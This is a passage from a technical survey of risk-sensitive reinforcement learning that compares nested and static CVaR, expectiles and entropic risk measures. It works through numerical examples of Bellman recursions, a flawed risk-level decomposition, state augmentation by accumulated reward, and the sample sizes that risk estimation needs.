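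Without discounting, applying a risk measure at every step can make the value infinite. Suppose each step costs 1 and the process then ends with probability 0.5, so the mean return is −2. CVaR at α = 0.5 counts only the worst half of outcomes, in which the process always continues. The equation becomes V = −1 + V, which has no finite solution. At α = 0.8, the weight on continuing is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and V = −1 + 0.625V gives about −2.67. In *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, Çavuş and Ruszczyński derive conditions under which the risk stays finite, and call a system that meets them risk transient.

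Iancu and colleagues show that nesting a risk measure, or applying it again at every step, can give a more or a less cautious value than applying it once to the whole episode. Suppose an episode starts with a fair coin flip. Heads leads to a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, while tails always leads to 8. The CVaR at 50% after heads is also 8, so the nested value is 8. The static CVaR is lower, at 7.2, because the worst half of all episodes contains every 0 and otherwise only 8s.

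Time-consistent measures can also bound the static value. Using the ordinary mean at one of the steps always gives a number at or above the static value. To guarantee a number at or below it, the last step must use the worst case. For the two flips, the static value is 3, while CVaR followed by the mean gives 4 and CVaR followed by the worst case gives 2. Calculating how tight such bounds are is computationally hard in general, but easier for CVaR.

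### An adversary at every step

Dynamic measures have another interpretation that makes their caution easier to justify. Every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected return over some set of probability distributions, as if an adversary picked the worst one. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the original distribution does.

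Grand-Clément explains how this connects risk to robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent prepares for the worst ones. With a nested coherent measure, the adversary chooses new transition probabilities at every step, separately for each state and action. For CVaR they must satisfy

p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α

where P is the original model. With static CVaR the adversary has a single budget for the whole episode, because the ratios p/P multiplied along any path may not exceed 1/α.

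In the coin-flip example with α = 0.5, the nested adversary can double the probability of tails to 1 and then double the probability of the lower return to 1, so the return is always 2. This makes a path of probability 1/4 four times as likely. The static adversary can at most double that probability, so the lowest average it can reach is 3, with returns of 2 and 4 each having probability 1/2.

A nested CVaR of 2 therefore guarantees an expected return of at least 2, as long as no transition is more than twice as likely as the model assumes. This may be what an engineer with an unreliable model wants, although the guarantee doesn't cover transitions to which the model wrongly gives a probability of zero, because the adversary cannot use them. An engineer with a reliable model who wants to know about the worst half of episodes needs the static CVaR, because the nested CVaR doesn't measure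 this.

### Learning the value from samples

Ordinary Q-learning needs only one sampled next state per update, because averaging r + γV(s′) over many samples gives the expectation it needs. The CVaR of a single sample is the sample itself, so averaging these would give the mean again instead of the CVaR. A program could draw several next states from the same state, as Ruszczyński and Zhang do in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. They apply a risk measure to each small batch of draws and define a new measure as the average of the results. The simplest version is the expected value of the worse of two draws. But a robot in the real world usually can't return to the same state to draw again.

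Some measures permit learning from single samples because they are elicitable, meaning that they minimise an expected loss:

M(X) = the y that minimises E[L(X, y)]

With squared error as L, the minimiser is the mean. A learner can reduce the average loss one sample at a time, without knowing the distribution. The expectile uses squared error too, but weights shortfalls and surpluses differently:

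(1 − α) E[min(X − y, 0)²] + α E[max(X − y, 0)²]

At α = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. According to Luo and Delage, it is the only coherent measure that is elicitable. Let δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) be the error after a step, and ζ the learning rate. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 2ζ [(1 − α) min(δ, 0) + α max(δ, 0)]

This is the same rule as Neuneier and Mihatsch's weighting of learning errors, with κ = 1 − 2α. Their agent with κ = 0.9 was in effect learning a dynamic expectile at α = 0.05. The definition also explains what κ means for a single step, where the expected surplus above the expectile is (1 − α)/α times the expected shortfall below it, or 19 times at α = 0.05. Over many steps, the expectile is as hard to interpret as nested CVaR, and it also depends on when information arrives. At α = 0.25, the expectile is 4 for the single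 draw and 3.5 for the two flips.

CVaR is not elicitable on its own, but the pair of VaR and CVaR is. A 2023 method by Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea learns both by minimising one joint loss. Luo and Delage point out that this loss is not convex and that its gradients may be unstable. They use two simpler updates, with a learned quantile q(s, a) alongside Q(s, a) and the target x = r + γV(s′):

1. Lower q by (1 − α) times its learning rate if x is below q, and otherwise raise it by α times that rate. The movements balance when a fraction α of targets falls below q, so q settles at the VaR.
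2. Move Q towards q − max(q − x, 0)/α, using a much smaller learning rate, so that q is nearly settled from the point of view of Q.

For Fast at α = 0.1, q settles at 10. Then 95% of samples move Q towards 10 and 5% move it towards 10 − 30/0.1 = −290. These targets average −5, which is the correct CVaR. Occasional extreme targets like −290 make the learning noisy when α is small.

Luo and Delage prove that both methods converge for tables of states and actions, under the usual conditions on learning rates. For CVaR they also assume that the estimates stay bounded. Most earlier methods for improving randomised policies needed the adversary's transition probabilities, which are hard to compute. Luo and Delage instead use ordinary experience to make actions with a higher risk-adjusted Q more likely. They prove that, for a table, this finds the best policy if the learning rate is small enough.

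### Four tests with a safe side and a risky side

Luo and Delage tested their two algorithms on tasks where cautious behaviour is easy to recognise.

| Task | Source of risk | α for expectile | α for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | the shortest path crosses a cell with a random reward between −20 and 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cliff walk | sideways moves beside a cliff slip over it 20% of the time, for a reward of −100 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
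| Lunar lander | each step in the right half adds random reward between −6 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Inverted pendulum | each step to the right of a line adds random reward between −20 and 20 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The results are averages over 10 random seeds. In the maze and the cliff walk, both algorithms learned to take the longer, safer path. An earlier expectile method did too, but more slowly, because it discards its data after each update. In the other two tasks, which use neural networks, the earlier expectile method failed to learn a reasonable policy. The 2023 CVaR method generally did poorly in all four tasks.

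On the lunar lander, the expectile algorithm spent more time in the quiet half than a risk-neutral algorithm, and its worst fifth of returns had a higher average. The CVaR algorithm also spent more time there but performed slightly worse than the risk-neutral one. Luo and Delage attribute the weaker performance to the difficulty of tuning three learning rates at once. On the pendulum, both algorithms stayed on the quiet side more than the risk-neutral one did.

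The tests show that the algorithms learn to avoid noise, but they don't show that the learned values are accurate. Dynamic risk is hard to measure directly, so for the lander and the pendulum Luo and Delage report a static CVaR, estimated from the worst 3 of 15 episodes. In both tasks the added noise has a mean of zero, so avoiding it need not reduce the expected return.

The neural-network tasks also required mild caution. Luo and Delage tried α = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for CVaR and chose 0.9 both times. They found that performance fell when α was too small. An α of 0.9 lets the adversary make each transition only about 11% more likely, but a ten-step path can become up to 2.9 times as likely.

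### Tasks that never end

For a machine that runs indefinitely, a designer may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, had already solved discounted and average versions of the risk-adjusted problem by dynamic programming. The average version has the form

g + h(s) = max over a of M[r + h(s′)]

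where g is the risk-adjusted reward per step and h(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start in s.

Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, give one algorithm for solving the problem with a known model and two for learning from samples. They prove that the known-model algorithm converges to the optimum. They prove the same for the first learning algorithm, a general one that combines sample batches of different sizes. The second learning algorithm can use data from a different policy, but it works only for a family of risk measures that includes the expectile, and they show its convergence only in experiments.

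Judging risk at every step can matter more in this setting than in a short episode. A reward that is 1 or −1 with equal probability in every round is certain to have a long-run average of 0, like the cost that alternates between 100 and −100, so a static measure of that average shows no risk. The dynamic CVaR at 50% is −1 per step, the same as if the agent lost every round.

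## Whether whole-episode risk can be computed from state to state

A dynamic risk measure has a Bellman equation by construction. A static measure, such as the CVaR of the total return, is easier to interpret, but its definition does not guarantee that an algorithm can compute it state by state. For a fixed policy, an algorithm can compute static risk this way at least approximately. Finding the policy with the best static risk is much harder, and several published methods for it are wrong.

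### Which statistics have a recursion

The mean return from a state follows from the next reward and the mean returns of the next states. The mean squared return does not follow from the next states' mean squared returns alone. If G′ is the return from the next state, then

E[(r + G′)²] = E[r²] + 2E[rG′] + E[G′²]

and the middle term depends on the mean of G′. An algorithm that stores both numbers for every state can update both. In 2019 Rowland and colleagues named this property Bellman closedness. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if, in every process, the next reward and the same statistics of the next states are enough to calculate the statistics of the current state.

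Few sets qualify. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, restate the result of Rowland and colleagues for undiscounted problems. Among expected utilities, the only closed sets consist of the averages of

G^ℓ e^(λG), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, L

When λ = 0, the family consists of the mean, the mean square and the higher moments, which is why the variance can be computed recursively. When L = 0, its only member is the exponential utility used in the entropic risk measure.

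The CVaR of a state cannot always be computed from the CVaRs of the next states alone. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to A or B, and B always returns 5. If A always returns 0, the CVaR at 50% is 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for the state before them. If A instead returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, its CVaR is still 0, but the CVaR of the earlier state rises to 2.5 because the worst half of all episodes now contains as many 5s as 0s. Marthe and colleagues know of no finite closed set that contains CVaR or a quantile.

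### Computing the whole distribution

The alternative is to compute the entire return distribution and apply the risk measure at the end. For a fixed policy without discounting, the distributional Bellman equation is

P(G = x from s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) P(G = x − r from s′)

The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state, it shifts the return distribution of every possible next state by the reward for moving there, then mixes the shifted distributions, weighting each by the probability of that next state.

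Return distributions are difficult to store because, if each step has two possible rewards, 70 steps can produce up to 2⁷⁰ different returns. Programs therefore replace each distribution with a simpler one after every step. The most common method, the quantile projection, keeps the N quantiles at levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N) and gives each the same probability.

With too few values, this approximation can miss a rare disaster. The policy Fast returns −20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 10. With N = 20, the lowest quantile level is 0.025, so one of the 20 values is −20 and the other 19 are 10, which matches the true distribution exactly. With N = 5, the lowest level is 0.1, so all five values are 10 and the estimated CVaR at 5% is 10 instead of −20.

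Marthe and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let H be the number of steps, Δ the width of the range of possible returns, and L the largest factor by which the risk measure can magnify an error in the distribution. Then

error in the risk measure ≤ L × H × Δ/(2N)

Each projection moves the quantiles by at most Δ/(2N) on average, and the errors of H projections can add up. Since Δ usually grows with the number of steps too, the bound grows with the square of the horizon. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest outcomes. For an exponential utility, L grows exponentially with the range of returns, but that measure has an exact recursion, so it doesn't need the approximation.

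One test of the bound used a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The return can take only 71 values, so the exact distribution is easy to compute for comparison. With N = 1,000, the bound on the average error of the quantiles was about twice the actual error. For CVaR at 10% and 25%, the bound had to be rescaled by a factor of 5 to compare it with the measured error, but both the bound and the error grew with the square of the number of steps.

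The guarantee is weak. For CVaR at 10% over the whole chain, the error bound is 10 × 70 × 70/2,000 = 24.5, for a return that lies between 0 and 70. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 would take 49,000 quantiles per state. But the bound is inversely proportional to the number of quantiles, so with a known model and a fixed policy, more computation can make the error as small as needed.

### When the best action depends on past rewards

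If the agent sees only the current state, choosing a policy raises a problem that more computation cannot solve. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The state at the second step is the same after either first reward, so the agent cannot base its choice on which one it received.

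| Second step | Possible returns | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| always take 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| always gamble | 0, 2, 3 or 5 | 1 |
| gamble only after a 2 | 1 (half the time), 2 or 5 | 1 |
| gamble only after a 0 | 0 (a quarter of the time) or 3 | 1.5 |

Choosing at random doesn't help an agent that ignores the first reward. Whatever fixed probability it gambles with, the worst half of its returns still averages 1. The agent has to remember the first reward to reach 1.5.

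After a first reward of 2, the gamble can only hurt, because it adds returns of 2 to the worst half of episodes. After a first reward of 0, the agent is already in the worst half, so the average over nearly all remaining outcomes matters. The gamble averages 1.5, against 1 for the safe option.

An agent that applied CVaR again after either the 0 or the 2 would refuse the gamble, because the gamble's worst half is 0 and the alternative is a sure 1. Its CVaR measured from the start would then be 1. The best plan takes the gamble after the 0 but not after the 2, so it takes more risk after bad luck than after good luck. This may look perverse to someone watching only the second step, but anyone who wants the best static CVaR has to accept such plans.

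### Adding the collected reward to the state

Bäuerle and Ott's remedy from 2011 is to put the reward collected so far into the state. The algorithm can then use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. For each target b, it finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b, and it keeps the b with the highest result. In the example:

| Target b | After a 0 | After a 2 | b − 2 × expected shortfall |
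|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | either | 1 |
| 2 | either | either | 1 |
| 3 | gamble | take 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | gamble | either | 0.5 |

The best target is 3, and it gives the right policy and the right CVaR.

The same device works for many other measures. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply it to every measure of the form

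max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }

where u is a utility function that never falls as returns rise and never gets steeper. CVaR and the entropic measure are special cases. They store the remaining budget, b minus the rewards so far, which carries the same information as the collected reward.

Value at risk (VaR) needs a different outer search. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) starts from any policy and computes its VaR, λ. It then searches for the policy with the lowest probability of a return at or below λ, using a state that includes the distance to λ. If that probability is below α, the new policy has a higher VaR, and the method repeats these steps from the new policy. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

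In the example, always taking 1 gives a VaR of 1 at the 50% level. Gambling only after a 0 lowers the probability that the return is at most 1 from 0.5 to 0.25, and raises the VaR to 3. No policy lowers the probability that the return is at most 3 below 0.75, so the search ends. Xia and Pan prove that at least one optimal policy never randomises, though it may depend on the history.

### Repairs to the enlarged state

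The extra variable can take a continuum of values even if the original process has only a few states, and Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice. Vamplew and Foale pointed out that the agent also has to keep observing its rewards after training.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, identify two further weaknesses in Bäuerle and Ott's version for tasks that never end. Let z be the reward collected so far minus the target. With discounting, z becomes (z + r)/γ after a reward r, where the division by γ expresses the remaining gap in the units of the next step. The Bellman equation is then

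v(s, z) = max over a of γ E[v(s′, (z + r)/γ)]

This equation contains no reward. Everything that matters for CVaR appears only at the end of the episode, so a learning program gets no signal before then. Worse, v = 0 in every state satisfies the equation, so a program that starts with a table of zeros, as many do, stays at zero. The correct solution grows without limit as z falls, and value iteration finds it only from a starting guess in a narrow class of unbounded functions.

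Their repair pays the agent at each step for the reduction in its shortfall:

r̃ = max(−z, 0) − max(−(z + r), 0)

In the example with a target of 3, the agent starts with z = −3. A first reward of 2 cuts the shortfall from 3 to 1, so the agent immediately receives 2. If it then won 3 from the gamble, it would receive only 1, because reward above the target doesn't count. Over an undiscounted episode, these amounts add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so maximising their sum gives the same policy as before.

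The new equation has one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting guess. Muni and colleagues also show that z can stay within a fixed interval, which they divide into a grid, and they derive limits on the error due to the grid spacing. A single run yields policies for every α, since changing α only changes the best starting target.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same idea for episodes of fixed length and a wider class of measures. They replace each step's cost c with f(x + c) − f(x), where x is the original cost accumulated so far and f is the function whose mean they want to minimise. Bowling and colleagues used the corresponding rise in utility as a reward. Chávez and Li conclude that an optimal policy needs only the accumulated cost from the history and never has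 to randomise.

According to Muni and colleagues, two proposals from 2026 still have some of these weaknesses. Kim and Min's method obtains a recursion for static CVaR by learning two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for its probability, but only for a finite horizon. The distributional equation by Bäuerle and co-authors still provides its signal only at the end of the episode.

### A popular decomposition that fails

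In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed a different extra variable, the risk level, which has the advantage of always lying between 0 and 1. The proposal builds on the adversary who makes bad outcomes more likely. Suppose the next state is s with probability p(s), and the adversary changes this to ζ(s), which may be at most p(s)/α. Then, for a fixed policy,

CVaR_α(G) = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) CVaR_α′(G | s), where α′ = α ζ(s)/p(s)

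The new level α′ records how much of the adversary's budget is left. If the adversary has already made s as likely as it can, α′ is 1, and the CVaR from there on is the mean. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) write the level at any later step as α times the product of the adversary's ratios along the path.

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent pick the best action separately for each state and level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows with a one-step example that this is a mistake. The process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and α is 50%. In the first state, the agent can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it and get −50 with probability 0.4 or 100 with probability 0.6. In the second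 state, the return is always 10. The table gives the expected return for three values of ζ that the adversary can choose for the first state, after it has used the rest of its budget on the gamble.

| ζ for the first state | Accept | Decline | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each policy is the lowest value the adversary can force, which is −14 for accepting and 0 for declining, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The decomposition instead takes the higher value in each row and then the lowest of these, which gives 4, a value no policy achieves.

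The decomposition is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary chooses ζ, whereas a real policy has to be fixed beforehand. In the decomposition, the agent can switch to accepting whenever the adversary puts more than 0.6 on the first state. At exactly 0.6 the two actions tie, so the program may return the policy that accepts, whose real CVaR is −14. A finer grid of risk levels can't fix this, because the calculation above uses no grid.

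Hau and colleagues list several papers that relied on the decomposition, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that nobody noticed the flaw because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Godbout and Durand also found that the decomposition fails to recover the optimal policy. Bäuerle and Ott's method is unaffected, because its search over b is a maximisation, and an algorithm can carry out two maximisations in either order.

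For the same reason, Hau and colleagues were able to prove that a decomposition by risk level does work for VaR. A published decomposition for the entropic value at risk is wrong even for a fixed policy, because it can overstate the value and make the policy look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues derived a correct formula for a fixed policy, but it also fails when the agent uses it to choose actions.

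### Acting on a learned distribution

A simpler method, from distributional reinforcement learning, is for the agent to learn the return distribution of every action in every state and take the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR. Many programs do this, but Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that the policy it produces is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

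After a first reward of 0, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and the gamble on 0 or 3. The gamble's CVaR at 50% is 0, so the agent takes the sure 1. Its static CVaR is then 1, but the gamble would have made it 1.5, so the rule doesn't optimise static CVaR.

Suppose the agent can now choose between a guaranteed 2.5 and the two coin flips from the discussion of dynamic measures, which lead to 8, 6, 4 or 2. The return from the flips has a CVaR of 3, so the agent chooses them. An agent with a dynamic CVaR would value them at 2 and take the 2.5. The rule applies CVaR at every step, as a dynamic measure does, but each time to the distribution of the total future return, as a static measure does.

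Lim and Malik proposed a correction in which the threshold for the tail moves with the rewards received, and showed that an optimal CVaR policy solves their modified equation. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik didn't show that repeated updates reach that solution, and that their program has to estimate the threshold from the same distribution it is still learning. Moghimi and Ku add that the correction covers only the case where a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The example with a first reward of 0 or 2 falls outside that case.

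### Why only exponential utilities remain

For undiscounted problems of fixed length, Marthe and colleagues rule out a better algorithm for choosing actions by CVaR from the full distributions. They consider an idealised algorithm that stores every return distribution exactly, works backwards, and in each state keeps the action whose distribution scores highest. They prove that this algorithm optimises a measure in every process only if the measure has two properties.

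One is the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because the algorithm chooses in each state without considering the other states the agent might have reached. CVaR violates this condition. A sure 1 has a higher CVaR at 50% than the gamble on 0 or 3, but if each is mixed half and half with a sure 3, the gamble has the higher CVaR, 1.5 against 1. The same reversal occurs in the example, where the agent gets the 3 if its first reward is 2. Quantiles also violate independence.

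The other property is that adding the same constant to two returns must not reverse their order, because the algorithm chooses without taking into account what the agent has already earned. Ranking returns by their expected square root violates this. It puts a sure 5 above an even chance of 11 or nothing, but puts the gamble first once the agent has already earned 100.

Together these properties leave very little. A continuous measure that satisfies independence ranks returns by some expected utility u. If adding c never changes the ranking, then u(x + c) and u(x) can differ only in their zero point and unit:

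u(x + c) = k(c) u(x) + m(c)

Differentiating with respect to x gives u′(x + c) = k(c) u′(x). Raising the return by c therefore always multiplies the slope of the utility by the same factor, which is true only if the slope is constant or exponential. Among continuous measures, the algorithm can optimise only the mean, the entropic risk measure, and measures that rank policies in the same way as one of these.

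The idealised algorithm already has all the information in the distributions, so learning them does not extend the range of risk measures that an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards. Bäuerle and Ott's method doesn't contradict the theorem, because it changes the state. Marthe and colleagues note that some programs that choose actions by a distorted mean sometimes reach a higher average return, and suggest that the distortion changes how they explore. These results don't contradict the theorem either, because a higher average return is not evidence that a program has found the best CVaR.

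### The exponential Bellman equation

The entropic measure escapes the problem because an exponential turns sums into products:

e^(−β(C + G)) = e^(−βC) × e^(−βG)

Here C is the reward collected so far and G the return still to come. The first factor is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. Howard and Matheson's 1972 equation for the best policy follows directly:

V(s) = max over a of −(1/β) log Σ p(s′, r | s, a) e^(−β(r + V(s′)))

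In the example, the agent prefers the gamble on 0 or 3 to a certain 1 if β is below about 0.48, whatever the first reward was. A policy that gambles only when the first reward was 0 can therefore be optimal only at the exact β where the two options tie.

If a policy chooses actions at random, the exponential average must also be taken over the actions, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) explains. Random actions add to the spread of the return like any other source of chance, so they can't be left out, whereas a designer using a dynamic measure can choose whether to include them. There is always an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state at each step.

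Discounting complicates matters. Write ERM_β for the entropic measure. Then

ERM_β(γG′) = γ ERM_γβ(G′)

so an agent that starts with β has to use γβ at the next step, γ²β after that, and so on. It becomes less cautious as time passes. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that meets the choice between a sure 1 and the gamble would take the 1 at the start, but would gamble from the eighth step onwards. The recursion still works, but the best action depends on the time as well as the state.

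Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, avoid this by dropping the discount. They prove that in a process that is sure to end, a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is optimal for the entropic measure. Their result allows both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier results needed stricter conditions. It also extends to the entropic value at risk. That measure is the highest total over all β, so its best policy is also the best entropic policy for some β.

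Without discounting, however, the equation may have no finite solution. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the exact conditions under which repeated updates converge. Suppose a process gives a reward of −1 per step and ends after each step with probability 0.5, so the mean return is −2. At β = 0.5, the entropic value is about −3.1. Each extra step halves the probability of an episode of that length but multiplies its exponential term by e^β. Once e^β reaches 2, at β ≈ 0.69, the terms in the expectation stop shrinking and the value is minus infinity.

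For tasks without a fixed time limit, the information that the best policy may need is:

| Measure of the return | Without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | state | state |
| Entropic measure, EVaR | state | state and time |
| VaR, CVaR | state and past rewards | state and past rewards |

A practical argument for the entropic value at risk is that its level α is easier to choose than β, it is coherent, and its best policy is simple. But it represents a different preference from CVaR, so it is not an easier way to compute CVaR. In the example, knowing the first reward does not help to optimize the entropic value at risk, and a policy that ignores that reward has a CVaR of 1.

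*Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, 2026) nevertheless uses entropic policies to approximate optimal policies for other risk measures. It computes the best entropic policies for the whole range of β and uses them as starting points for improving VaR, CVaR or the probability of missing a target. This is a reasonable compromise when the enlarged state takes too much computation, but the example shows that entropic policies can fall well short, reaching 1 instead of 1.5.

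*Long term sequential decision making under risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) addresses how far such approximations can fall short of the optimum for measures that reweight the ranked returns of a whole episode. On the paper's benchmarks, its planner returned a solution with either a certificate that it was optimal or an explicit limit on how far it might be from the optimum.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

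So far the agent has known its model, and past rewards have mattered only because they count towards the total. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, past transitions also matter as evidence about those probabilities.

Benyamine and colleagues illustrate this with the process that earns 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability X. X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and stays fixed for the whole episode, and γ = 0.5. The expected return, averaged over X, is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Substituting this into the Bellman equation with the average X of 0.5 gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.39, or about 1.35. The recursion is wrong even for the mean, because a process that has already continued once is likely to have a high X.

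They then ask which measures of this uncertainty have a Bellman equation on the original states. Among monotone measures that depend only on the distribution, only the worst case and the best case qualify if the probabilities stay fixed. The mean also qualifies if the probabilities are redrawn at every step. CVaR fails because its value for the sum of two independent quantities can differ from the sum of its values for each quantity.

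The entropic measure is the one exception when the model is known and there is no discount, but it also fails when the model is uncertain. The uncertain transition probability multiplies the value of the next state, so the measure has to scale in proportion to its input, and the entropic measure does not. A recursion on the original states therefore requires either planning for the worst model or applying a risk measure at every step, which gives a value that is harder to interpret.

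The cases in which Benyamine and colleagues find no recursion largely match those already known to be computationally hard and to require policies that depend on the history. One example is maximising a quantile of the expected return over a fixed but unknown model. They leave open whether a Bellman equation on the original states exists exactly when some optimal policy can ignore the past.

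## How much data a risk estimate needs

So far, the calculations have mostly assumed known probabilities. In practice, an engineer usually has only a record of episodes and must estimate the risk from it.

### Plain simulation

The simplest method is to run the policy n times and treat the observed returns as the whole distribution. The estimated mean is the average return, and the estimated failure probability is the fraction of episodes that entered an error state. The estimated CVaR at 5% is the average of the worst 5% of returns, so with 1,000 episodes it uses only 50 returns.

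In 1,000 episodes, the policy Fast crashes 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose a sample contains only 43 crashes. Its mean return is 8.71, which is 0.21 above the true mean of 8.5. Its worst 50 returns come from 43 crashes and 7 ordinary episodes, and they average −15.8, which is 4.2 above the true CVaR of −20. The same 7 missing crashes cause both errors, but the error in the CVaR is 20 times as large because the CVaR averages over 50 episodes instead of 1,000.

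If the sample contains 57 crashes instead, the worst 50 returns are all −20 and the estimate is right. The estimate can therefore be too high but never too low, and it averages about −18.4. CVaR estimates from simulation generally have this bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula chooses the target b that gives the highest result, and in a finite sample that result is partly due to chance, so the policy looks slightly safer than it is.

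Fast's VaR at 5% is even harder to estimate. The estimate is −20 if the sample has at least 50 crashes and 10 otherwise, and each happens about half the time. More episodes do not help, because Fast's quantiles jump from −20 to 10 at exactly 5%.

If returns are Gaussian, the standard error of the estimated CVaR at 5% (the typical size of its random error) is about 2.5 times that of the mean. Estimating this CVaR as precisely as the mean therefore takes about six times as many episodes. At 1%, it takes about 21 times as many.

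An estimate of the entropic measure depends on whether the sample contains a disaster. The Extreme distribution, which returns −140 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 10, has an entropic value of about −94 at β = 0.1. A sample of 100 episodes gives that value if it contains one disaster and about −101 if it contains two. But 37% of samples this size contain no disasters and give an estimate of 10. Estimating the risk of failures this rare requires the special methods described in the next section.

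### Lower and upper bounds

Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat (2023) prove in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* that any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² steps to estimate the mean, variance, VaR or CVaR of a policy's total discounted cost to within ε. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. They consider a fixed policy whose costs an observer can record step by step, restarting the process at will.

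One proof uses a process with a single state and a Gaussian cost at each step. Its two versions differ slightly in mean cost, which makes the mean, VaR and CVaR of the total cost each 2ε higher in one version than in the other. Estimating any of these numbers to within ε would therefore reveal which version produced the data. Because the costs are noisy, telling the versions apart takes at least on the order of 1/ε² steps, so the estimate needs that many too.

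Plain simulation nearly achieves this rate. Since a discounted process may never end, Thoppe and colleagues cut off each run after T steps. For m runs with rewards between 0 and 1, their result for CVaR implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [√(11 log(6/δ)/(mα)) + γᵀ]

The square root covers the random error from having only m runs, and γᵀ covers the rewards after the cut-off.

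The rate 1/ε² leaves out large constants. Suppose γ is 0.99, so returns lie between 0 and 100, and an engineer wants to estimate the CVaR at 5% to within 5 of its true value, with 95% confidence. With runs of 500 steps, the formula requires about 560,000 runs, or 280 million steps. That many runs is enough for any return distribution, but most distributions need fewer. If the returns are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.8.

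By the same formula, halving α doubles the number of runs. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the largest possible return by 10, so the same absolute error takes 100 times as many runs, each about ten times as long. If the error only has to stay the same relative to the largest return, the number of runs doesn't change and only their length grows. For the variance, the number of runs needed for a fixed absolute error grows faster, with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, because variance is in squared units.

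For VaR, Thoppe and colleagues also have to assume that the distribution has a minimum density around the quantile, which rules out Fast.

The lower bounds use Gaussian costs, or costs that grow as ε shrinks, while the upper bounds assume bounded costs. This difference matters little in practice, because even estimating the bias of a coin, whose outcomes are bounded, takes on the order of 1/ε² flips.

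### Learning from parts of episodes

Plain simulation uses only the total return of each episode. Suppose 1,000 episodes start at A, another 1,000 start at B, and all pass through the same junction. To estimate the risk from A, plain simulation uses only the first 1,000, although the others also contain evidence about what happens after the junction. Temporal-difference learning uses all 2,000, because it updates the estimate for each state from the estimate for the next one. This relies on the Markov property.

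The distributional Bellman equation allows an agent to learn a whole return distribution in this way. In the quantile version, which Dabney and colleagues introduced, the agent stores m estimates θ₁(s), …, θₘ(s) for each state s. Estimate i stands for the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m). After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent does the following:

1. It computes m targets, r + γθⱼ(s′), one for each estimate at the next state.
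2. For each estimate θᵢ(s), it finds the fraction f of the targets that lie below it.
3. It changes θᵢ(s) by the learning rate times (τᵢ − f).

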